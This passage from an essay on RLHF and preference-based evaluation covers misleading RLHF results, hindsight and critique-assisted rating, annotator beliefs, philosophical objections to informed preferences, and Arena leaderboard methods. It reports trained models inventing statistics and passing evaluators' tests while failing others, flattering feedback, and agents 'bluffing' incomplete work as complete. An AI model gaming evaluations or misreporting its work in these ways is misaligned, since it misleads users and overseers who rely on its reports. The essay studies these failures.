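The last column covers only items that the models got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the models were correct hardly more often. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. They also wrote programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed other tests.

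Whether ordinary RLHF causes this is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, re-examined the code for the passage task. The reward models had no access to the passages. The model in training received only the opening of each one, which left out the information needed to answer roughly 88% of the questions. A model without that information can't get much reward by answering correctly, so it learns to give answers that sound correct. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose above 70%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

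They corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting texts short is common in training software, and that they had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

The re-analysis is a good reason to doubt that a well-built RLHF process would mislead people as much as these figures suggest, but it does not change the evidence that evaluators often missed errors. Even before RLHF, people given three minutes approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers about the passages in the table, and more persuasive arguments raised that share. Annotators who compare long answers in a few minutes probably make some of the same mistakes.

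*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between satisfaction and truth. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a test set in a marketplace, the same training increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true).

### Judging after the outcome

Anyone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. In simplified form:

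immediate rating = value of the outcome the person expects after reading the response

hindsight rating = value of the outcome that follows

A model can raise the immediate rating just by raising people's expectations, as Response A does by praising the story. The hindsight rating rises only if the advice works or things turn out well by chance.

Developers could wait for the real outcome before asking people to judge a response. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting people's judgements over time, because a single judgement can mislead when the consequences come later or depend on things a person discovers only by following the advice. Waiting slows data collection, though, and many users won't come back to report what happened.

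*RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by showing evaluators, before they rate a response, a simulated account of what happens to someone who acts on it. The paper tests this on three tasks in which the model works as a consultant. Training on these ratings served users' interests better than training on immediate ratings, both in simulations and in experiments with people, and users stayed about as satisfied. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulated outcome may not capture situations with many stages, and proposes simulations that develop as circumstances change.

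Judgments made in hindsight can also be wrong. If the magazine accepts one story in a hundred, our user will almost certainly be rejected after either response, and may blame good advice for it. If the story is accepted by luck, the user will credit the praise. A real outcome also shows only what followed the response the user received, not what would have followed the other.

A simulation can show both, but someone has to decide what the simulated editor likes and when the simulation ends. If the editor likes abrupt endings, evaluators will come to prefer Response A. If the simulation ends on the day of the rejection, they'll never learn that the user gave up writing a month later.

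### Help with finding faults

Critiques can inform annotators before the outcome of a response is known. A model or another person points out possible faults in a response, and the annotator checks them before choosing. For example, an annotator with four minutes to compare two responses giving feedback on a short story might skip the story and prefer Response A. After reading a critique that says A ignores how alike the two sisters sound, the annotator might check a page of dialogue and switch to B.

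Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws planted to mislead them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. Their critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

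There is less evidence on whether assistance helps annotators catch errors that are meant to convince. Wen and colleagues note that, apart from Saunders and colleagues, most researchers who study such assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Annotators most need help with these errors.

A critique also affects what annotators pay attention to. An annotator who reads three criticisms of response B's tone and none of response A's accuracy will probably give tone more weight, even if every criticism is fair. Annotators can check a critique of a program by running the program, but they have no similar test for a short story, so the critic's idea of good fiction may replace their own.

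### What annotators believe about the model

Annotators may also be wrong about the model they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the inland road is better if it sometimes swerves, even if the annotator sees clips of the car completing both routes safely. An annotator who overrates the car will prefer the clip of the cliff road, and training on that choice may teach a car that swerves to drive there.

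The researchers adapt the Bradley–Terry formula to include these beliefs:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(α × S₁) ÷ [exp(α × S₁) + exp(α × S₂)].

S is the sum, over the steps in a clip, of how much better or worse each action is than the agent's usual behaviour, given how well the annotator expects the agent to act afterwards. The number α sets how consistently the annotator chooses the clip with the higher S. The regret method from the grid games works the same way, but it assumes the agent will act perfectly afterwards.

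They also prove a limit on the damage in a simple setting where annotators choose without random error. If the annotator misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most

δ ÷ (1 − γ),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each later step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.7, an error of 3 can cost at most 10. The more the future matters, the more a wrong belief can cost.

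Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with a goal and some cliff squares. Simulated annotators assumed that the agent would move at random some fixed share of the time, and the researchers varied both the assumed share and the true share. The table shows the average reward after training.

| Annotator assumes | Agent makes no random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
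| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief about an agent as the one whose comparisons lead to the best-performing agent. They expect this to be an accurate belief, and it was in three of the four columns of their table. In the other column, where 10% of moves were random, annotators who assumed a perfect agent trained a better one than those who assumed correctly. An ideal belief in this sense is good for training, which is not quite what philosophers mean by being well informed.

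The human study used simulated driving videos. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with one faster and one more cautious drive. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 per group. They used only the answers people gave with extreme confidence.

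People who had watched the crash chose the cautious drive more often than people who had watched the safe drive (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no introductory video. The study supports the claim that beliefs about a model influence comparisons. The researchers didn't test whether correcting those beliefs yields a better model, and they have not yet tried the method in a full RLHF process with human annotators.

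A chatbot annotator may also choose differently when better informed. Suppose one response gives the exact dose of a medicine and another gives a range and suggests asking a pharmacist. An annotator who thinks the model rarely makes mistakes may prefer the exact dose. If the developer showed the annotator that the model gets one dose in ten wrong, they might prefer the other response.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators typical examples of the current model's behaviour before they compare its responses. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a developer who hid the model's failures could steer annotators towards preferences that suited the company.

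### Deciding what counts as informed

All these methods give people more information, but somebody has to choose what to include. Our user could learn how often the magazine rejects stories, how editors feel about sudden endings, or how many beginners give up after harsh criticism. The first two facts favour B and the third favours A. People partly construct their preferences while answering, so the order of these facts might matter too. Richard Arneson's definition of an ideally considered preference requires all the pertinent information but doesn't specify who decides what is pertinent.

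Someone must also decide when reflection stops. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes per passage. *DxHF* (2025), which tested an interface that breaks responses into smaller parts for annotators to compare, excluded people who took less than ten seconds per response. Ten seconds is a sensible minimum for catching careless work, but it doesn't establish how much reflection is enough. Without a time limit, people can stop when they find the answer in the passage. Readers of a short story have no such signal, and someone reading it for the fifth time may be reflecting more deeply or getting bored.

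A developer who collects ordinary choices and corrects them for known errors may still face these decisions because, as Gabriel objects, inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions about how rational people are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias towards simple explanations can't rule out some absurd accounts of people's behaviour, including that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible. If a user keeps asking for praise, the data won't show whether this is a weakness the developer should correct for or a preference it should respect.

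### Objections to full information

Philosophers have asked whether ideal preferences would deserve authority even if someone could find them. In 1986, Peter Railton gave an influential account of the kind these critics question. He held that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

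David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how anyone could know all the lives open to them well enough to rank them. Descriptions may not convey what a life is like, so the informed self would apparently have to experience each one. But some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who remembers living in a modern city can't experience a sheltered religious community as someone who has never left it does. The informed self could forget each life before trying the next and then remember them all together, but we would have little reason to trust its judgement after such an ordeal. Sobel adds that a vastly improved self might regard ordinary life much as we regard life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the real person would be better off dead.

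Connie Rosati makes a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People need particular traits to appreciate particular lives, and the temperament that lets someone enjoy a hermit's life may make a politician's life unbearable. Anyone who could appreciate all these lives would differ so much from the original person that it is unclear why their wishes should determine what is good for that person. Our user could fairly ask why they should defer to someone so different, even someone with the same childhood.

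Railton's account offers part of a reply, since it asks what the informed self would want for the actual person. A fully informed version of our user would not need feedback, because they would already know every fault in the story, but they could still want the real user to receive Response B. This doesn't answer Rosati, though, because the informed self is still like a stranger to the user, even if its advice is good.

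A more modest reply is that people rarely need full information. To choose between A and B, the user needs to know whether the criticisms are accurate, what editors look for, and how they themselves tend to react to criticism, but not what it would be like to be a hermit. A person can learn all this in an afternoon without becoming a different person. The reply works well for most requests to a chatbot, but less well when a user asks whether to leave a marriage or a religion. Someone also has to judge which facts are relevant to the choice.

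Sobel later defended idealisation against a different challenge, from David Enoch. *Why Idealize?* (2005) argued that philosophers who base a person's good on that person's own attitudes have no principled reason to replace the actual attitudes with improved ones. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel replied that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing, so their attitudes are about the thing itself and not a mistaken picture of it. This seems right about our user, who wants to send off a story that an editor would like and is mistaken about whether an editor would like this one. Sobel's reply supports giving people relevant facts, but it doesn't require appealing to a version of them that knows everything.

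### Whether stated preferences are good enough

Some people in online discussions of RLHF argue that developers don't need ideal preferences yet. They concede that feedback is biased and that a reward model will learn the biases, so the resulting AI would conform to the values people state rather than those they would hold after correcting their errors. But they argue that such an AI would probably still be safe enough, and that it would give people time to work out what they really value or to build a system that could help them do so.

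The argument is strongest when the aim is to prevent disasters. People don't need to reflect for long to say that an assistant shouldn't help with a poisoning, and a model that had learned only such judgements would avoid a great deal of harm. The argument's supporters can also accept everything Sobel and Rosati say, since they don't claim that the data contain anyone's ideal preferences. Our user may get more flattery than they would want on reflection, but they can still complain, and the developer can retrain the model.

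This last point is also the easiest part of the argument to challenge, because it assumes that people can recognise a serious failure when they see one. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers were less reliable on harder questions, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved many wrong answers that they had no time to check. Random errors in the feedback might matter little, but if the errors consistently favour responses that look fine, the people who were supposed to use the extra time to correct the system may not notice that it needs correcting. The argument therefore gives developers a reason to prioritise better-informed judgement where mistakes are serious and hard to see, and to rely on quick comparisons elsewhere.

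### Standards instead of ideal preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong foundation for alignment, and their reasons also apply to idealised preferences. They hold that preferences result from deliberation about reasons and values. Better information may improve those preferences, but it doesn't show which reasons an assistant ought to act on, and rational choice theory doesn't rule out consistent but unacceptable preferences. Gabriel raised a similar difficulty about well-informed people with malicious aims.

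Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. Suppose our user knows that the ending is too sudden, knows how editors react, and after calm reflection would still rather hear that the story is perfect. Response A then satisfies an informed preference. Under this proposal, the developer should still ask whether a good assistant would call the story perfect. A good assistant might praise the story's strengths and offer to discuss its faults later.

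Under this proposal, the people who negotiate a standard can still be as badly informed as people who compare responses. They might agree that the assistant should constantly encourage beginners without knowing how this affects them. But they would set the standard only occasionally and could debate it in public for months, whereas an annotator judges thousands of pairs alone, spending minutes on each. A sensible standard would also require the assistant to find out what the user hopes to get from the feedback, so the user's preferences would still influence the answer.

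## What preference tests of finished models show

Developers usually test a finished assistant much as they trained it, by asking people to compare answers. They then report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people chose one model's answer over another's. The win rate depends on how the developer counts ties. If a new assistant wins 50 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 50% if ties count as losses, 60% if each counts as half a win, and 62.5% if the developer excludes them.

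A win rate also depends on the opponent. The largest InstructGPT model and GPT-3 each had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Ouyang and colleagues report that annotators preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time (±3 points), but 71% (±4) when a short text before each request prompted GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for such a text, and the team used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. Because the reward model was trained to predict annotators' preferences, this choice made GPT-3 a stronger opponent and 71% the more demanding result.

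### From a win rate to alignment

Ouyang and colleagues wanted their model to do what users intended. Requests can leave that intention unclear, so they measured success mainly by annotators' preferences. That is reasonable, but a reader who remembers only the aim and the 85% figure may think InstructGPT did what users wanted 85% of the time.

The contractors who supplied the training comparisons also did the main evaluations. The test requests came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training, but they used the same service as the training customers, for similar purposes. A high win rate under these conditions shows that the model learned to produce what these annotators mark as better.

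A preference test can be circular when it asks the same question used in training. In the earlier short story example, 90% of annotators chose the praise in Response A when asked which response they would rather receive, and 30% chose it when asked which would help the user more. Suppose a developer trains a new assistant on answers to the first question until it always writes responses like A, while the old assistant writes responses like B. The new assistant would win 90% of the time if the developer tested them with the first question, and 30% of the time with the second.

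InstructGPT's evaluation was less circular than this because the researchers changed the annotators' priorities for the final test and measured some things without asking which output was better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the request, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

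Preference and safety also conflicted in one test, which used requests chosen to provoke toxic text. A version trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic model, but annotators liked its outputs least, so a win rate alone would have hidden its low toxicity. The researchers suggest that it may have written very short or broken responses.

Held-out annotators showed a similar preference for InstructGPT, so the model had not learned only the quirks of one team. This result doesn't establish whether the annotators were asked the right question, because both groups did the same task and neither had any use for the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues say that more work is needed on requests where people disagree about what the model should do. Two groups can produce the same overall win rate and still disagree about those requests.

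### Votes on one's own requests

Public leaderboards let people vote on answers to requests they wrote themselves. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It shows two responses at a time and hides the models' names until the visitor votes or declares a tie. By Arena's own count in June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

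These voters are closer to real users than InstructGPT's annotators, since they know what they meant by their request. If our user pasted in the short story and voted for Response A, nobody would have to guess whether they wanted encouragement. But the vote, like a thumbs-up, is still only a stated preference. Some voters may use the answer they chose and others may only be curious about the models, and we can't tell which from their votes.

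The companies have much more at stake. LMArena (2026) announced in January that investors had valued it at $1.7 billion and that it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. It says it works with companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it also ranks.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains why Arena doesn't simply average win rates. Averaging would make a model compared mostly with weak opponents look better than it was, and it would require comparing every model with every other. Bradley–Terry ratings account for the strength of opponents and can rank models that were never compared directly, assuming that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

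InstructGPT's results can be used to check how well win rates against a shared baseline predict direct comparisons. Against a model trained only on demonstrations, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, and a version of GPT-3 trained on a public collection of tasks called T0 won 26.8%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, InstructGPT should beat the T0 model about 88% of the time. In direct comparisons it won 79% (±4). The predicted order was correct, but the predicted gap was too large, perhaps because annotators treated each pair differently or because the comparisons used different samples of requests.

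### Small gaps at the top

A chart of ranks can make small differences look large. Arena reports ratings on a scale like the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The expected win rate of a model that leads by d points is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The table applies this formula to Arena's text ranking for 16–22 November 2026, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1527 (±10).

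| Model | Place | Rating | Carbon's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1520 ±5 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1506 ±6 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 1501 ±4 | 54% |
| GLM 5.3 | 30 | 1482 ±5 | 56% |

In a hundred comparisons between the models ranked first and thirtieth, voters would choose the lower-ranked one about 44 times. IT之家 cautions that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences rather than an absolute test of ability, and that readers should treat gaps within the margin of error as ties.

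The ranking of models also varies with the kind of request. No OpenAI model was in the top ten for text that week, but OpenAI had four of the top ten places on Arena's ranking for building web pages.

### Length, style and facts

People who compare answers tend to favour longer ones. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for the length of summaries, their model's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. A reader can reasonably prefer a longer summary that covers more, so the model may have deserved those points.

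Arena makes a similar adjustment, which it calls style control. It adds features such as length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how people would have voted if the two responses had matched in those features. This helps in comparing models' other qualities, but it doesn't show what better-informed voters would choose, because they might still want headings in a long answer.

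In July 2026 Arena introduced another adjustment, for factual errors. Arena takes a sample of votes, extracts the claims in each response that a web search could settle, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The response with the higher average probability wins on factuality, by a margin that grows with the gap between the two averages. A response that makes no checkable claims ties with an accurate one and beats an inaccurate one. Arena then fits a single set of ratings to the votes and the factuality results, with a default weight of 25% on factuality. Users have to switch the adjustment on.

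After checking over 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality and their popularity with voters. Most top models lost points as the weight on factuality rose. OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual, and Anthropic's were generally more popular. That may help explain why OpenAI's best text model ranked only 18th in August, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), a report by the Iranian news agency Mehr News.

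The factuality adjustment is a step towards informed preferences, since most people would presumably not want an answer they knew was false. But Arena chose the 25% figure itself, and the votes don't show how much accuracy voters would trade for a clearer explanation. The adjustment also can't help with the short story, because no web search could settle whether "the sisters talk exactly alike". Arena would probably leave that comparison out of the factuality calculation and count only the vote.

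### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version of one of them, Maverick, reached second place on the leaderboard. Meta had released a different version to the public. The leaderboard's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). They also released more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

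The organisers then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models. It came 32nd, according to a social media post in TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta had some defence, because no rule specifically forbade customised models and the model's name included the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out.

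The main complaint was about disclosure, because people who read the ranking thought it described a model they could use. Under a policy Arena (2026) updated in April, developers must confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to publish. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

It's harder to say what was wrong with optimising for votes in itself. LMArena has argued that when testing before release helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing!" If votes recorded what people want from a chatbot, the experimental Maverick would have been the better product, and Meta's mistake would have been to release a different version. Anyone who thinks the emoticons won votes without making the answers more useful is applying a standard other than votes, as Ziegler and colleagues did when annotators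 favoured their copying model.

### Choosing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues found a broader problem, which is that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 unnamed Meta models on the leaderboard in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Every rating contains some luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several ratings is on average higher than a single rating, even if all the versions are equally good.

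The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the gain from testing more versions, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, so the simulation is better evidence that testing more versions raises the score than of how much it does.

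Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores differed by no more than expected from chance. It also said that any developer may submit as many versions as it likes, capacity permitting. The first point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from chance differences. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

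The researchers also tested whether a developer could train for the leaderboard. They fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from Arena's requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved its performance on other tasks only a little. This is the same circularity as InstructGPT's on a larger scale, except that here developers compete for the data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received about 30% combined.

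### What people do with the output

To test revealed preferences, a developer can give users different models at random and record what they do with the results. Random assignment matters because users who choose a model for themselves may also bring it different work. Arena (2026) uses this approach in Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents that carry out longer tasks such as writing software or analysing files. It ranks them without pairwise votes. For each measure of success,

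effect of a model = average result in sessions with that model − average result across a baseline mix of models.

At launch, the ranking averaged five measures, which Arena updated in November 2026. Two recorded what users said, either by marking a task as a success or failure or by praising or complaining in their messages. A third recorded whether users who corrected the agent accepted its fix or gave up, which is closer to revealed preference because giving up means forgoing the result. The other two counted the agent's technical errors and did not measure preferences.

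Arena also records whether users download finished files, and counted over 50,000 downloads in one week. It didn't include downloads in the original ranking, although downloading a file is better evidence that someone wanted it than praising it is. Downloads are imperfect evidence too, since someone may download a spreadsheet only to check whether it works.

Users can also be wrong about whether the agent finished. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If a user believes the agent, they may mark the task as a success, accept the file and only later discover that work is missing. Behaviour measured during the session would not show the user's mistake.

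Votes and outcomes often agree. *Computer Agent Arena* (2026) collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer and found that votes depended mainly on whether the agent did the task correctly. But when overall task completion was comparable, people also favoured agents that interacted well and corrected themselves.

For the short story, a developer could give some writers an assistant that tends to praise and others one that tends to point out faults, then compare how many revise the story and which suggestions they keep in the next draft. This would measure whether writers used the feedback, but a reader who didn't know which assistant each writer had used would have to judge whether the draft improved.

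### Whether people still endorse the answer

To get closer to ideal preferences, a developer could ask people the same question again after they have had time to use the answer and learn more. The developer would show both original responses without saying which one the person chose, and add relevant facts, such as an editor's comments on the story. Unlike in the repeat checks that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, the developer might hope to see a change of mind, if the person has learned something.

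The main practical difficulty is that many people won't reply. Suppose 200 writers choose between A and B, and 120 of them (60%) choose A. A month later 110 reply, and only 29 of those (26%) choose A. The true figure is 14.5% if all 90 missing writers would have chosen B, and 59.5% if they would all have chosen A. The developer can conclude that many of the writers who replied changed their minds, but can't say how far opinion moved overall. Writers who gave up after a rejection might be the least likely to reply.

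A developer could narrow this range by paying people to return, though those who return for money may differ from the others. The developer could also ask a comparison group again without showing them any new facts. If they changed their answers just as often, the new facts probably didn't cause the changes in the first group.

### What to report with a win rate

A developer could report six facts with any win rate. The table gives them for an invented test comparing a new assistant with an old one on short-story requests.

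| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact question | "Which response would you rather receive about a story of your own?" |
| Whose view the question asked for | The annotators' own. 20 paid annotators from one supplier; none had written any of the stories |
| What they knew | The request, both responses and the full story, with four minutes to decide; not where the writer hoped to publish |
| What was at stake | Their pay, which did not depend on their choices; they had no use for the feedback |
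| Repeat reliability | Each annotator repeated 15 pairs a week later, in reversed order; they made the same choice in 213 of 300 repeats (71%) |
| How the developer pooled answers | 1,000 comparisons, one annotator each, equal weight, no ties allowed; the new assistant won 620 (62%) |

The table shows that no writer was asked about their own story and that annotators often changed their minds. Without it, the developer might announce that writers prefer the new assistant. If the new assistant mostly praises and the old one mostly criticises, the test would have favoured the new assistant less had the question been about helping the writer.

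A claim such as "people prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time" can be corrected with the same facts. OpenAI's contractors compared outputs for customers' requests under the company's instructions. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was prompted to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues come close to this wording when they write that "labelers" prefer InstructGPT.

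In November 2026, visitors to Arena compared unnamed models' answers to their own requests, and their votes placed Gemini 4 Carbon among the top few models. Its lead over second place was within the margin of error, and its rating implies that visitors would choose it over the thirtieth-placed model about 56% of the time. These votes don't establish that it is the AI model users like best.
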